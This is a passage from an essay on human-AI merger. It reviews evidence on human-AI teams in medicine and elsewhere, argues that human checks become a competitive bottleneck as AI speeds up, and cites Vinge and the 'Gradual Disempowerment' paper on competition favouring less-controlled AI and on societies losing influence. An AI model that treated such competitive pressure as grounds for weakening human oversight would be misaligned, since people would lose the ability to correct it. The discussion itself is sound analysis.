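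In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 made a correct suggestion in 178 cases where a doctor's first answer was wrong, but the doctors corrected only 85 of those answers. They were much better at resisting bad advice, and only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Some caution about AI is sensible, but here the doctors lost more correct answers by not following GPT-5's suggestions (93) than they saved (68).

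Members of the public have a different problem, which is that they often fail to make good use of a capable model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, which was worse than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Many users left out important symptoms, and they often failed to pick out the right suggestion from a model's answers. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may ask better questions.

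When AI improves people's performance in tests, the gains don't always carry over to real work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and after statistical adjustment the estimate slightly favoured the AI group.

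The most recent summary, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when the most unusual experiments were excluded. More capable AI has therefore not yet turned the loss into a gain. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so it offers little evidence about the models of late 2026. AI agents did the searching, reading and calculating, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step.

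One exception is *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), in which people who decided how much stock to order after seeing a language model's recommendation did about 10% better than either the people or the model without the other. In every case, a conventional algorithm also gave advice. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human's predictions about new ventures with the best model's did not improve on the model's, but the study merged the predictions afterwards and let nobody discuss them.

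Dividing the work may help more than having a person and an AI answer the same question. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that where AI is already better at a decision, adding a person has repeatedly made the result worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. People still do some tasks better than today's AI, which leaves plenty of room for such designs, but that room will shrink if AI improves at those tasks.

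A brain implant would not obviously solve this problem. The doctors saw the right diagnosis on the screen and rejected it, so receiving it faster would not have helped. A closer merger that left no separate human judgement to overrule the AI might avoid the problem, but it is hard to say what the human part would then add.

### The bottleneck argument

Joining with AI works as a strategy only if people who do it can compete with rivals who leave humans out. Suppose an AI takes an hour to reach a decision and a person takes another hour to check it. A rival using the same AI without the check is twice as fast. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, it needs six minutes, but the check still takes an hour, so the rival is 11 times as fast. If the AI becomes a hundred times as fast, the rival is 101 times as fast. The speed disadvantage of including a person grows as the AI improves, even though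 the person is no slower than before.

Vinge similarly argued that safety rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would also make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. A slow human partner would put a machine at the same kind of disadvantage. Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies have looked after people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they may become less responsive to people as AI takes over those roles.

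One reply from defenders of human involvement is that checking pays for itself when mistakes are expensive. If an AI makes a million-dollar mistake once in every 1,000 decisions, and a person catches half of those mistakes, each check saves $500 on average, which is worth an hour of an expert's time. If the AI improves to one such mistake in 100,000 decisions, a check saves only $5, and a company concerned only with money will stop checking. Society may still want the check, because some mistakes would harm people who have no share in the company's profits.

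A law can require companies to keep people involved when competition pushes them to cut people out. If the law binds every competitor, cutting people out no longer gives any of them an advantage, at least within one country's borders. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. But a legal duty to involve a person doesn't ensure that the person has any real influence. Someone who has to approve a thousand AI decisions a day barely controls the system but still takes the blame for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator in this position a "moral crumple zone."

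People may also prefer that humans do some things, even when machines do them better. Engines have been stronger than every chess player for about twenty years, but fans still follow the human champions. Some of Kasparov's contemporaries compared this to footraces, which people still hold although cars are faster. Kasparov rightly calls the analogy spurious, since cars don't help anyone run, while engines have changed how people play. But the preference for human contests is real. It protects activities that people value *because* a human does them, such as sport and some kinds of care. It is unlikely to protect a human role in designing computer chips, trading shares, or AI research, which would go faster without people if AI could do it alone.

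These replies make a fair case for keeping people in charge of AI, but a much weaker one for merging with it, since people can oversee AI from outside, as a judge or a safety inspector does. Oversight may even work better that way, because a separate machine is easier to switch off than a part of your own mind.

A close link would also let people and AI influence each other. Alsheryani wants people to shape AI by joining it, but worries that the AI might take over the brain's decisions or give other people a "back door" to control us. He takes comfort in the principle that "a creature cannot eliminate its creator", but this principle is unreliable because several inventors have died using their own inventions.

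Kurzweil's timetable also poses a problem, because it puts superintelligent AI years before the merger. People would need another way to stay safe in the meantime, and if that worked, they would no longer need the merger for safety.

### Vinge's sinister elite

Vinge had hoped intelligence amplification would be a safer route to the singularity, but was disappointed. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Evolution has taught people to see competition as deadly, and an enhanced person would still have those instincts. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one based on "fang and talon".

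This contradicts the claim that humans would supply the values AI lacks. People would bring love and conscience to a merger, but also jealousy, tribal loyalty and ambition, and the first to merge might be unusually ambitious. But today's AI learns from human writing, so it is not built from nothing in Vinge's sense and may pick up some of the same faults.

Supporters can reply that new technology starts with the rich and then gets cheaper, as mobile phones did. This is less reassuring if progress is fast. If enhanced people's abilities doubled every ten years, those who had to wait five years for the technology would be behind by a factor of 1.4. If abilities doubled every year, they would be behind by a factor of 32. The early users could use that advantage to stop anyone else from catching up.

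So far, though, AI assistance has often narrowed the gap between people. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support workers, whose productivity rose by 15% on average when they got an AI assistant. Most of the gain went to the less experienced. ZackS were also amateurs, and they beat grandmasters. Cheap tools that anyone can use may therefore narrow the gap in a way that an expensive operation would not. But in both cases everyone in the comparison could get the technology, whereas Vinge worried about what happens when most people can't.

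### What closeness to AI does now

The ideal of a shared life with AI depends on that life being good for people, not on winning a competition. Companion chatbots provide some early evidence about whether it is good for them.

In experiments that Julian De Freitas and colleagues published in 2025, a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a further study, the companion kept reducing people's loneliness over a week.

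Longer trials are less encouraging. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported on 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who spent the most time with it each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent, and to socialize less.

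That last finding, which made headlines, is the weakest part of the trial. The participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and lonely people may simply have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one made people lonelier.

In trials with 3,532 people, also reported in 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly an AI model behaved as though it wanted a relationship with the user. People became most attached to a model that did this moderately. After a month, the researchers found no benefit to people's psychological or social health, although some people still wanted to keep using the AI.

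AI companions can still be useful, since an hour of relief matters to someone who is lonely. But people can become attached to a companion without benefiting from it, and a company that earns money from use has more reason to increase the attachment than the benefit. Anyone who proposes an emotional bond with AI as the goal for humanity needs to show that the bond does people good over years, and no trial has run nearly that long.

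### Should people want to merge?

Some philosophers would object to merging with AI even if it worked. Michael Sandel argues in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) that the wish to redesign ourselves reflects a drive for mastery, which makes it harder to appreciate abilities as gifts. People who see their talents as luck have a reason to share the rewards with those who were less lucky. Sandel fears that if people could choose and buy their talents, the successful would feel they owed nothing to anyone. He was writing mainly about genetic enhancement, but paying to merge with AI would raise the same worry.

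Francis Fukuyama raised a political objection in a 2004 essay that named transhumanism, the movement to enhance people far beyond their natural limits, as one of the world's most dangerous ideas. He argued that equal rights rest on a human essence that everyone shares, and that enhanced people might claim greater rights than the rest. Nick Bostrom replied in 2005 that enhanced people could have dignity without others losing theirs, and that modern societies already give equal rights to people of very different abilities. Bostrom is right in principle, but Fukuyama's fear is about what the powerful would do, and they have often denied others equal rights when they could.

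Supporters of integration disagree about how much authority people should have. Kapusta wants AI to have more say where it is stronger, as in analysing large amounts of data, but insists that people keep the final authority over ethics and long-term human welfare. As an illustration, the manifesto gives people 90% of the authority over ethical decisions and 10% over data processing, though the figures are arbitrary. In Labash's merger, AI is the senior partner, and people contribute beauty, spontaneity and the pleasure of "a nice warm chai on a cold morning".

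Labash's examples are appealing, but none requires a merger. A person can enjoy the tea without a connection to AI, and it isn't clear that the connection would improve it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar goes further in *Humanity's End* (2010), arguing that radical enhancement could cut people off from the experiences that give their lives meaning. It is hard to know in advance whether it would, because the enhanced person might value different things and be glad of the change. But the person deciding doesn't yet have those values and can reasonably refuse.
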